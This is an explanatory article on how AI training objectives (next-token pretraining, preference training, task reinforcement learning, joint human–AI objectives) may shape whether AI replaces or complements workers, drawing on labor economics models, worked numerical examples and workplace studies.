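# AI training objectives and whether AI replaces or complements workers

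## What do substitution, complementarity and training objective mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over people's work or make it more valuable. Economists call a technology a labor substitute when it lowers demand for a given group of workers, and a labor complement when it raises that demand. The same technology can be a substitute for one group and a complement for another. The outcome depends on what the technology costs, how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper, and what employers decide to do. It may also depend on the training objective, which is the quantity an AI model is trained to increase or reduce. Some models are trained to predict text that people wrote, some to finish tasks alone, and a few to help someone. It is plausible that models trained in these different ways would work with people differently.

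*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a 2026 policy paper by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, illustrates the economic side with three imaginary tools for people who inspect and repair aircraft. About 161,000 Americans held this job in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and they need vocational training and a federal certificate to do it unsupervised.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors. It directs the wearer step by step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repair. People stay on the job only because robots cannot yet do the physical part. Airlines no longer have to pay extra for certified technicians, so pay falls, even if the lower cost leads airlines to hire more technicians.

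A trained mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes to the AMT Assistant, which suggests tests and procedures, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. The mechanic can then take on rare faults they couldn't handle before. Junior mechanics gain the most, but senior mechanics now face more competition.

AMT Liftoff prepares the same mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in a simulator and then with live support in the field. Hardly anybody does this work yet, so the mechanics who move into it don't take jobs from other workers.

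All three tools keep aircraft in service at lower cost and raise output per worker, but they differ in how they affect the market value of knowing how to fix an aircraft.

### The task model

Economists usually study this by breaking jobs into tasks, units of work that a person, a machine or both can do. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* summarizes a task-based model of the whole economy by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In its simplest form, the model orders all tasks on a line so that people's advantage over machines grows toward the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, N. The line always has length one, so a new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom. Buyers spend the same amount on every task.

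With those assumptions the wage follows in one step. People do a fraction N − I of the tasks, so they collect that fraction of total spending, which equals total output Y. Divide by the number of workers L:

W = (N − I) × Y / L

The fraction N − I is also labor's share of national income.

In an economy with ten workers, an output (Y) of 100, N = 1 and I = 0.4, people do 60 percent of the tasks and each worker earns 6. Firms then automate another tenth of the tasks, so I rises to 0.5. If output stayed at 100, the wage would drop to 5, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and the savings raise output and with it the demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Output has to reach 120 to bring the wage back to 6. Automation therefore lowers the wage if it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces,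 but can raise it if it is much cheaper. In both cases labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, and extra output can't restore it because the share equals N − I, which doesn't depend on Y.

Better machines in tasks that machines already do are a simpler matter. Output rises, I stays put and the wage goes up.

New tasks raise N. Suppose automation has brought I to 0.5 and output to 110, for a wage of 5.5, and new tasks then raise N from 1 to 1.1. People do 60 percent of the tasks again, and the wage rises to 6.6 even if output stays at 110. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework it always raises both labor's share and labor demand. Using industry data, they attribute the slowdown in US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement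 and slower productivity growth. Reinstatement was large over a longer period. By one estimate that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

The formula has one kind of worker and one wage, so it cannot represent an aircraft mechanic losing while workers in general gain. Most of the worry about AI concerns this kind of loss.

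### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types to distinguish their effects on particular groups of workers. A pro-worker technology, in their terms, makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. By expertise they mean the know-how for a specific task, which commands a price only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn around $40,000 and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. Most of the examples below come from electrical work.

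| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their present tasks better | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their present tasks better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
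| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: people get work that did not exist | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensing | Up | Up | Yes |

A better hand tool counts as ambiguous because it can lower the price of the work it speeds up. An electrician with an electric stripper wires more rooms per day, but if the price of wiring falls faster than the volume of wiring grows, electricians earn less than before. The oximeter is ambiguous because the medical technician who uses it gains while other workers may lose. It lets the technician read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds, where the job once took someone to draw the blood, someone to analyze it, and a doctor or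 nurse to interpret the result. New task creation is the only one of the five that counts as unambiguously pro-worker, solely because it has no incumbents whose price could fall. Fiber optics and networked buildings, for example, called for planning and installation skills that nobody was selling before.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition is incoherent. Gans points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that expands capabilities tends to lower their price. Gans uses education as a counterexample. Nobody believes that schooling is of doubtful benefit to workers, but the table would classify it that way, as an expertise-leveling technology, because teaching everyone to read wiped out the premium that literate people used to earn.

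The objection is a good reason not to treat "pro-worker" as an overall judgment of a technology. Somebody who cares about workers as a whole, including those trying to get into a trade, might well rank leveling tools above their place in the table. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, saying that technologies outside the pro-worker category can still be socially desirable and that today's spacecraft trainees will one day resent a "Liftoff II" that trains their competitors faster. New work doesn't necessarily pay well either. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and wages were low because the skills were abundant. The types are still useful for the more limited purpose of asking whose tasks an AI product changes and what happens to the price of those workers' know-how.

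Automation and augmentation describe who does the work. Automation moves a task from people to machines, while augmentation makes a person more productive or capable at a task they keep doing. Substitute and complement describe what happens to demand for workers. The two pairs are easy to confuse, but augmentation can reduce employment in an occupation, and automation can increase it.

### When cheaper work means more work

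Suppose a consultancy sells reports, and each report takes an analyst 10 hours. AI takes over 6 of them. The consultancy competes with others, so the price of a report falls in line with the labor cost, to 0.4 of what it was. How many more reports customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity, the number of reports gets multiplied by 0.4^(−ε). Each report now needs 0.4 of the old hours, so total human hours get multiplied by

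0.4 × 0.4^(−ε) = 0.4^(1−ε)

For a firm that used to sell 100 reports a month, which took 1,000 hours:

| ε | Reports sold | Human hours | Hours relative to before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 158 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 | 1.58 |

The AI is the same in every row and does the same six hours of each report. In the top row it is a labor substitute for analysts, and in the bottom row a labor complement. (The middle row is the assumption behind the wage formula, where spending on each task stays fixed whatever the price.)

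An industry's elasticity of demand can change over time, as it did in textiles. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, fits a simple model of demand to the rise and fall of employment in textiles, steel and cars. Jobs in such industries grew alongside rapid mechanization for more than a century, then shrank. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothing, as Bessen recounts in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, so cheaper cloth met a large pent-up demand. By the middle of the twentieth century people had plenty of clothes, and although machines kept making cloth cheaper, they no longer bought enough extra cloth to make up for the labor saved. A price cut of 60 percent may use up much of the demand that made the first few percent so effective at raising sales.

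The example also leaves out the cost of the AI. If the AI's fee per report equals two hours of an analyst's pay, the price falls only to 0.6 of the old one, and total hours become 0.4 × 0.6^(−ε) times their old level. When ε is 1.5, that is 0.86, so hours fall by 14 percent, whereas they rose by 58 percent when the AI was free. The break-even elasticity rises from 1 to about 1.8. It also rises if the firm keeps savings as profit, because the price then falls less.

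*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) finds a harsher result in a simulated labor market where firms can fill positions with AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and more of the lost jobs come from firms not hiring (13.0 workers) than from layoffs (8.6). Displacement nearly vanishes only at elasticities of 4 and 8, where unemployment rises by 0.7 and 0.3 points, though AI does about a third of the work in either case. The result probably differs from the consultancy's because each additional report there needs four human hours, whereas a growing firm in the simulation can fill a new position with an AI worker. Neither number is a forecast, and the threshold depends heavily on whether each extra unit of output still requires human work, which depends partly on what the AI can do alone.

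The number of hours also doesn't tell us whether the remaining four need the same expertise as the original ten. If the AI does the analysis and leaves the formatting, the consultancy can hire cheaper people, but if it does the formatting and leaves the analysis, the work becomes more demanding. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, summarize work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who find that automating the expert tasks in an occupation opens it to more workers and lowers its wages, while automating the inexpert tasks does the reverse. Navigation and ride-hailing apps automated an expert task in taxi driving by making knowledge of a city's streets unnecessary. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economywide average, by the calculations of Acemoglu and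 colleagues. The apps were a substitute for the expertise of people already driving in 2000, but a complement to the people who became drivers later.

### Better teams and demand for labor

Machine-learning researchers use the word complementarity differently. A person and an AI show team complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. For example, a mechanic might find 70 of 100 faults alone, a diagnostic model 75, and the two together 85. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which the combination did better than either alone and others in which it did worse than the person or the AI alone.

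Most experiments measure team complementarity, because a laboratory can score a few hundred decisions in a week, while changes in demand for labor appear in payrolls over years. But an airline whose mechanics find 85 faults instead of 70 might inspect more aircraft, or it might employ fewer mechanics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of task-level studies that found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. It adds that such gains can raise employment and wages if demand for the output grows enough, and can reduce them if it does not.

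Steele and Cruz imagine an occupation that produces reports using software and analysts' hours. They vary the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At first, 10 units of software and 10 hours of analysis yield 10 reports. Then AI doubles the effectiveness of the software. Output rises to 13.3 reports if the inputs are hard to swap (σ = 0.5) and to 14.8 if they are easy to swap (σ = 5). Extending their calculation shows that one more hour of analysis would add 78 percent more output than before the upgrade in the hard-to-swap case, but only 8 percent more in the easy-to-swap case. The technology that raises output more therefore raises the value of an analyst's extra hour less, so ranking the two by output alone would give the wrong order for the analysts.

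*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a whole economy in which AI raises output per worker no matter how easily it replaces labor, but raises the real wage only if it complements labor.

A technology can also be a labor complement for workers who never use it. The spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution made yarn cheap, which raised the number of weavers the industry needed, even though the machines did not make any weaver better at weaving. The demand for these weavers lasted until factories wiped out the handloom trade too.

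### Training objectives

The task model lets the variable I change without specifying how engineers built the machine. For AI, that process is worth examining. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve a score. Four kinds of score matter here.

Nearly every large language model starts with imitation-based pretraining. The model reads a very large body of mostly human-written text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. A model trained on aircraft maintenance logs lowers its penalty by predicting what the mechanic wrote next, including any mistakes, and the penalty does not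 depend on whether the aircraft was fit to fly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on which responses people prefer, rather than on what people wrote. Raters see two responses to the same request and choose one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce responses that the second rates highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. In this setup, the mechanic reads an answer and either approves of it or doesn't. That approval is some evidence that the answer is useful, but a clear and confident answer can win the comparison and still send someone to the wrong engine.

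In reinforcement learning on tasks, which researchers also call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check of the result rather than from a person's preference. The check might be whether software passes its tests or whether the answer to a sum is right. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. The task sits in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or problem with a grader attached. For aircraft, this could be a simulated engine with a hidden fault, where the model gets one point for finding the fault. Unless the designers put a real or simulated person into the environment, the model gets its points for finishing alone and earns nothing for stopping to ask the mechanic a question.

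A joint objective scores what a person, or a stand-in for one, achieves together with the AI. The same model would now earn its point if the mechanic found the fault after hearing its advice. It might do well by pointing out the one gauge the mechanic has not checked, or by staying quiet when the mechanic is already right. Training this way takes a lot of resources, because every practice round needs a person or a believable simulation of one. Because the objective measures team performance, a model that does very well on it could still let an airline manage with half its mechanics.

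These objectives mostly belong to different stages of training, and a commercial model usually goes through several. The AI company Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and varied datasets, then trained it substantially further to make it an effective assistant. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists more than ten trillion tokens (pieces of text), including prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a particular stage added to such a model than to ask whether the model learned to imitate people or to please them.

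### From objective to labor demand

A training objective affects jobs indirectly. It shapes a model's abilities and habits. Developers turn the model into a product, and employers decide how to use it. Their decisions, together with customers' response, change the demand for labor. The objective's influence can weaken or reverse at each step.

A model's abilities are what it can do, and its habits are what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as asking a question before it acts or explaining a recommendation. Two models could be equally good at diagnosing engines and still differ in whether a mechanic can work with them.

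The Automator and the AMT Assistant could run on the same model. As products, they differ in whether the software gives orders or advice and whether the user is expected to know anything. Tool-oriented design means building a system, through training, interface or both, so that a person keeps directing and finishing the work. A chat window on a general model may not be enough for that. According to MIT Sloan's write-up of a panel on the pro-worker paper, speakers said general-purpose models do not meet the needs of electricians, teachers or plumbers, who need data from their own field and tools suited to the task at hand.

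Once an AI tool is built, the employer decides how to use it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps that direct low-wage workers. Empowerment Companion gives custodial workers at a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest advice on their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists guess that the underlying technology differs very little, and they attribute the difference to the intention behind each app. They add that an employer could one day find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for surveillance. The effect of the search tool that US patent examiners use also depends on how it is used. If examiners spend the time it saves on deeper comparisons with earlier inventions, their judgment becomes more valuable, but if they only get through applications faster, the office may need fewer of them.

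Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that pro-worker AI is a way of using technology, not a distinct kind of technology, and they blame its scarcity mainly on the incentives and outlook of the firms that build and buy AI. If they are entirely right, the training objective hardly matters. But their examples don't settle this, because all of them take the model as given. Employers can only choose among the products that exist, and a product team may struggle to build an assistant from a model that was never trained to work with people.

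Developers also choose training objectives with customers in mind. A lab that expects to sell automation has a reason both to train models to do tasks alone and to package them as replacements for staff. Models trained that way would then be associated with job losses even if the objective itself did not cause them. To isolate the objective's effect, a researcher has to change the objective and keep the starting model, the interface and the users the same.

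## Does training on human data make AI a replacement for people?

If any training objective makes AI a substitute for workers, imitation-based pretraining, which teaches models to predict what people wrote, is an obvious candidate. The best-known version of this worry predates ChatGPT and comes from *The Turing Trap*, by the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have pursued this goal for too long, and that reaching it could concentrate wealth and power among those who control the machines.

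### The argument of the Turing Trap

The argument starts from the idea that an employer can choose between a worker and a machine that does the same job, so the machine's price limits the wage the worker can ask for. But a machine that does something people cannot do lets workers achieve more, and employers still need those workers. In Brynjolfsson's example, an entrepreneur will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

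People who know things a firm cannot do without have bargaining power. Historically, most such knowledge was in people's heads, where no firm could own it, and it was widely spread because nobody can know enough to run even a medium-sized business alone. But firms can own, transfer and concentrate digitized knowledge. A government could still share out the income of a fully automated economy, but people whose work nobody needs would have little leverage if those in control later changed the terms.

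Brynjolfsson adds that copying people leaves most of technology's potential unused. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and horse-drawn carts and treated illness with bloodletting. Most of the value created since then came from goods that did not exist in ancient Greece. Brynjolfsson argues that developers, employers and governments favor automation anyway, partly because existing jobs are ready-made targets and partly because the US taxes labor more heavily than capital.

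The point about ownership holds up best. The claim about competition is weaker, because a machine doesn't have to resemble a worker to displace one. One driver with a bulldozer replaces many people with shovels, even though nobody can push earth the way a bulldozer does. Brynjolfsson also notes that jet engines let each pilot carry more passengers farther, and that demand for flights then grew enough for airlines to employ more pilots. That increase in jobs depended on how customers responded and had little to do with how much an engine resembles a pilot.

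### Is predicting text a form of imitation?

Brynjolfsson uses "human-like" to describe what a machine can do. Imitation-based pretraining is a way of learning, and it doesn't always go together with human-like abilities.

Chess shows that an AI can learn a human skill without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and Brynjolfsson quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who says it is superior because "it hasn't learned from humans." Although its style looks alien to chess players, it does the same task better than they do. If many people had earned a living by finding good chess moves, AlphaZero would have put them out of work.

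AI can also be trained to predict things other than human behavior. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, learned from protein structures measured in laboratories, and it predicts a new protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The correct answer is a fact about the molecule and doesn't depend on what a biologist would guess. Biologists could not reliably work out these shapes from the sequence alone, so AlphaFold gives them a new ability, but it also competes with some of the laboratory work that used to be the only way to get a structure. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, point out that the techniques for predicting the next word also work on protein sequences, audio and chess moves.

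A model trained on human text doesn't end up as a copy of any particular human, partly because it learns from so many people's writing. GPT-3, which is small by current standards, trained on 300 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to get through that much. The model has to predict text written by chemists, lawyers and tenants, so it picks up some of what each of them knows.

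Another reason is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In a maintenance log, a mechanic might describe an engine's symptoms, then open the engine, see the fault, and write "cracked fuel line." The model has only the symptoms, so to lower its penalty for wrong predictions it must get better at diagnosing engines from written descriptions alone, which the mechanic never had to do. The training objective doesn't limit the model to human ability, but the data do impose limits. For example, a model can't easily learn from logs what mechanics notice with their hands and never write down.

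Whether a model will compete with a given worker depends on how much of the model's knowledge the worker already has, so we can't predict it from the fact that the model learned from human text.

### Information overlap

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a mathematical model. A person has some information about an uncertain quantity, gets an AI's recommendation and makes a decision. The benefit of the advice is

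benefit = value of the AI's information beyond what the person knows − penalty for combining the two badly

The first term can be large even when neither party is much use alone. In the paper's medical example, one patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each catch 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. After a single flag, the patient has only a 6.5 percent chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83 percent. But if the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5 percent.

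To measure the overlap, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of equally informative sources. The person has seen some of them, and so has the AI. Information overlap is the share of the AI's sources that the person has also seen. Precision measures how accurate an estimate is, and it equals the number of distinct sources behind the estimate if each source counts as one unit.

Suppose the person has 10 sources and the AI has 20. If they share none, the pair has 30. If they share 8, which is 40 percent of the AI's sources, the pair has 10 + 20 − 8 = 22. The AI still adds 12 sources to the person's 10, but the person adds only 2 to the AI's 20.

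Reaching 22 requires both of them to lay all their sources on the table. In the paper's model each offers only a single estimate, the average of its sources, and the person can't fully untangle which sources went into both. The best possible combination gives the person's estimate a weight of one seventh and the AI's six sevenths, for a precision of about 20.6. Real people tend to treat the two estimates as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. They would use weights of one third and two thirds, in proportion to 10 and 20, and so count each of the 8 shared sources twice. With no other prior knowledge, the expected squared error is then

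1/T + 2S/T²

where T is the number of sources the person believes the pair has (30) and S is the number they share (8). This comes to 0.051, which is a precision of 19.6.

Working with the AI raises the person's precision from 10 to 19.6. But the AI alone has a precision of 20, so an employer who cares only about accuracy would do slightly better by leaving the person out. At 40 percent overlap, the AI does better alone once its precision passes about 19. At 10 percent overlap, its precision would have to reach about 58, nearly six times the person's.

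Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves, depending on the overlap. The table shows where the best option changes, according to their formulas. It covers the case where the person's own information is worth as much as the background knowledge everyone starts with. The numbers are the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Information overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
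| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 percent (low) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67 percent (middle) | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85 percent (high) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps when its knowledge overlaps little with the person's. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, because it mostly repeats what they know and makes them overconfident in it. At high overlap, the person should work alone until the AI is better than they are, and then the AI should work alone. In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. If people combined their own estimates with the AI's perfectly, the pair would never do worse than the AI alone.

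That last result is less reassuring for workers than it sounds. The model has no wages in it, and few employers would pay a salary to go from 20 to 20.6. (How often real teams keep such an advantage is a matter for experiments.)

Training data could matter because they determine which sources an AI can draw on. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant across model generations as long as the models draw on the same pool, such as text from the web, and changes when they get new kinds of data or sensors. They do not test whether pretraining on human data raises overlap, and they leave measuring overlap to future work. The direction of the effect isn't obvious. The text of millions of people lowers overlap because it contains much that any one person has never read, but overlap rises in a narrow specialty if the model and the expert learned from the same textbooks.

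### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Researchers can check whether people and AI models get the same questions wrong, even though nobody can list all the sources a person has learned from. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares panels of three people with AI models on 3,957 questions. The panels got 62.5 percent right and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3 percent. The panels and Sonnet were both wrong on 22 percent of the questions, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors were unrelated (0.375 × 0.347). The correlation between the errors of people and models was 0.41, and between those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini it was 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so these numbers don't describe questions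 in general.

The overlap between human and model errors can be much lower. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a majority vote of 48 experts with models that had received further training on institutional records. The experts were wrong on 58 percent of 89 research pitches in management, and the models on 37 percent. Both were wrong on 22 percent, the same share as above, but here that is about what chance alone would produce. The sample of 89 pitches is too small to rule out a modest correlation in either direction.

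*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.22 between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in forecasting the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. It also reports a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark, but that figure is hard to interpret because the human forecasts in those data did worse than a constant guess of 50 percent would have. When Byun and Wilder prompted the model to reason as a contrarian, the correlation on the survey experiments fell from 0.22 to −0.34, although the model's own forecasts got worse. No other prompt they tried made the correlation negative. Still, a prompt doesn't change what a model learned in pretraining, so the pretraining data can't entirely determine how much the model's errors overlap with people's.

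*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) suggests that a model trained largely on medical text written by humans may absorb the shortcuts that mislead doctors, which would give the model's and doctors' errors a common cause. This is plausible and has some indirect support. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models and people make similar categories of error on 56 matched tasks, although the order of the material affects people more strongly and consistently. But a person and a model can make the same kinds of mistake on different cases, and these mistakes are a problem for the pair only when both fail on the same case.

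Difficulty is a rival explanation for why AI and people make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite an old software engineering experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones. Similarly, mammogram lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

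To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test people and models on the same cases, using models of similar ability but different training data. None of these studies does that. But they suggest that training on human data has not made models copies of people. Models' errors resemble other models' errors more than people's, both in Shi and colleagues' data and in a comparison, cited by Amoei and colleagues, of physicians and models on 2,133 medical cases.

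### A tool that learned from the best agents

The clearest workplace example of an AI trained on workers' own output is in customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents at a large US software firm, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions from small businesses by chat. The agents' AI tool is a version of GPT that an outside AI company trained further on past conversations. The company labeled each conversation with its outcome and flagged those by top performers, so the model learned to favor the best agents' practices over the average agent's. The tool shows suggested replies and links to technical documents only to the agent, who decides what to send.

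The firm introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because its training places and budget were limited. This let the economists compare how agents' work changed after they got access with how it changed over the same months for agents still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but the gains were at least as large when the economists used only the date an agent's team began. A pilot in which the firm assigned access at random gave similar results, though only 22 agents in it were given the tool.

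Access to the AI tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent. The most skilled fifth did not get more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. After two months, new agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that took agents without it eight to ten months to reach. Some of the gain came from learning, since agents who had used the tool still did better during outages than before they got it.

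*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The company's AI assistant diagnoses a customer's problem and proposes a solution. Weaker agents gained the most, while customers of the top fifth of agents gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem. Top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from the chat and answered more slowly, so the assistant may have done harm by interrupting a routine that worked.

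The overlap between what the model learned and what each agent already knows explains a good part of these results. A model that learned from excellent agents suggests little that another excellent agent doesn't know, but nearly everything it suggests is new to a beginner. The same model, with the same training objective, therefore helps some users more than others.

Whether the tool is a labor complement for beginners is harder to say, because the study has no data on wages or total employment. Beginners became more productive, and fewer of them quit. But if customers have a fixed number of problems, a 15 percent gain in productivity means the firm needs 13 percent fewer hours. Experienced agents are as good as before, but a firm that can get the same output from somebody hired two months ago has less reason to pay extra for experience. On the evidence so far, the tool looks like an expertise-leveling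 technology that helps beginners do the job and makes experts easier to replace. Both effects come from the same transfer of know-how, so a developer could not keep one without the other.

This also best illustrates Brynjolfsson's point about ownership. Top agents used to take their knowledge with them when they left. Now a model contains some of it, and the agents did not sell it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for such data. They also see a problem for the firm, because top agents increasingly followed the model's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop coming up with their own answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. The training data would allow the firm to eventually hire more beginners or to build a system that answers customers directly.

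### Automating a scarce skill

*The Turing Transformation*, a 2023 Brookings policy brief by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, accepts that AI researchers try to copy human abilities but argues that this need not harm workers. Automating a scarce, well-paid ability can open the work to people who lack it.

In the model, making a product requires two tasks. Only skilled workers can do the first one well, while anyone can do the second. Suppose there are 1,000 skilled workers and 2,000 others, each with two hours to work. Without AI, each skilled worker does both tasks and makes one unit, worth 1. The others earn 0.6 each outside the industry.

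AI then takes over the skilled task. Splitting the job between a machine and a person loses 40 percent of the output, and the AI costs 30 percent of what remains. But now all 3,000 people can spend both hours on the second task:

- They produce 6,000 × 0.6 = 3,600 units.
- The AI costs 1,080, which leaves 2,520.
- If firms compete for workers until all of that goes into wages, each worker earns 0.84.

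The other 2,000 workers' earnings rise from 0.6 to 0.84. Skilled workers, who could earn as much as 1 before, also end up at 0.84. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this a Turing Transformation. If the industry had only the 1,000 skilled workers, the same AI would reduce the total to be shared from 1,000 to 840. Adopting it would then be wasteful, but firms could still push wages down by threatening to adopt it, which is much closer to the Turing Trap.

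The brief applies this to medicine. An AI that diagnoses illness copies the skill that sets doctors apart, so doctors may lose, but nurses, pharmacists and paramedics could take on work they can't do now. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and 3 million for registered nurses. Machine translation is bad for translators, but one study cited in the brief found that it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent. The brief also disputes the other half of Brynjolfsson's argument. Computers and the internet did things that no human could do, so they should count as augmentation, yet they mostly rewarded educated workers and eliminated much middle-income clerical work.

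If the question is whether imitation itself is the problem, I'd put most weight on that last point, that AI's similarity to people is a poor guide to who gains and who loses.

The evidence for the optimistic half of the reply is weaker. The model assumes that the industry can sell 3.6 times as much at the old price, but in most industries the price would have to fall. It also assumes that workers receive the gains. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concede that the AI's owners may have enough market power to keep the gains, which would leave the 2,000 newcomers no better off. They present the Turing Transformation as plausible but leave open how common it will be.

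The reply also holds only if people keep the second task. A navigation app automates route-finding and leaves the driving to a person. In the brief's call center example, finding the right answer is the scarce skill and explaining it politely is the common one. But the tool also wrote the polite sentences and improved the agents' English. The agents were left to judge its suggestions, 38 percent of which they followed, and to handle the cases where it had none. A model pretrained on everyone's text can learn the common skills along with the scarce ones, so it is less likely than a navigation app to leave the rest of the job to people.

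## Does reinforcement learning on tasks favor replacing workers?

A model trained on everything programmers write can explain how to fix a bug and still fail to fix one, because the fix may take twenty edits and several failed tests. Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks to train models to complete this kind of work. Because this training usually has the model work without human help, it seems to be the training objective most likely to produce models that replace workers.

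### One training step

A common version of reinforcement learning on tasks is group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For example, the task might be to fix a bug, and the grader might be a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass.

1. The model attempts the task eight times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.
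3. The training software works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only while the model passes some attempts and fails others, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve.

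No person is involved in these steps. Suppose a client wants sales figures "by region", which could mean by country or by sales territory, and the grader accepts only one of the two, so a guess passes half the time. In a group of eight attempts, the model guesses in six, three of which pass, and asks the client what they meant in the other two. Those two fail because there is no client to answer. If the developers add a simulated client who answers, both pass.

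| Environment | Average advantage of guessing | Advantage of asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody answers | +0.26 | −0.77 |
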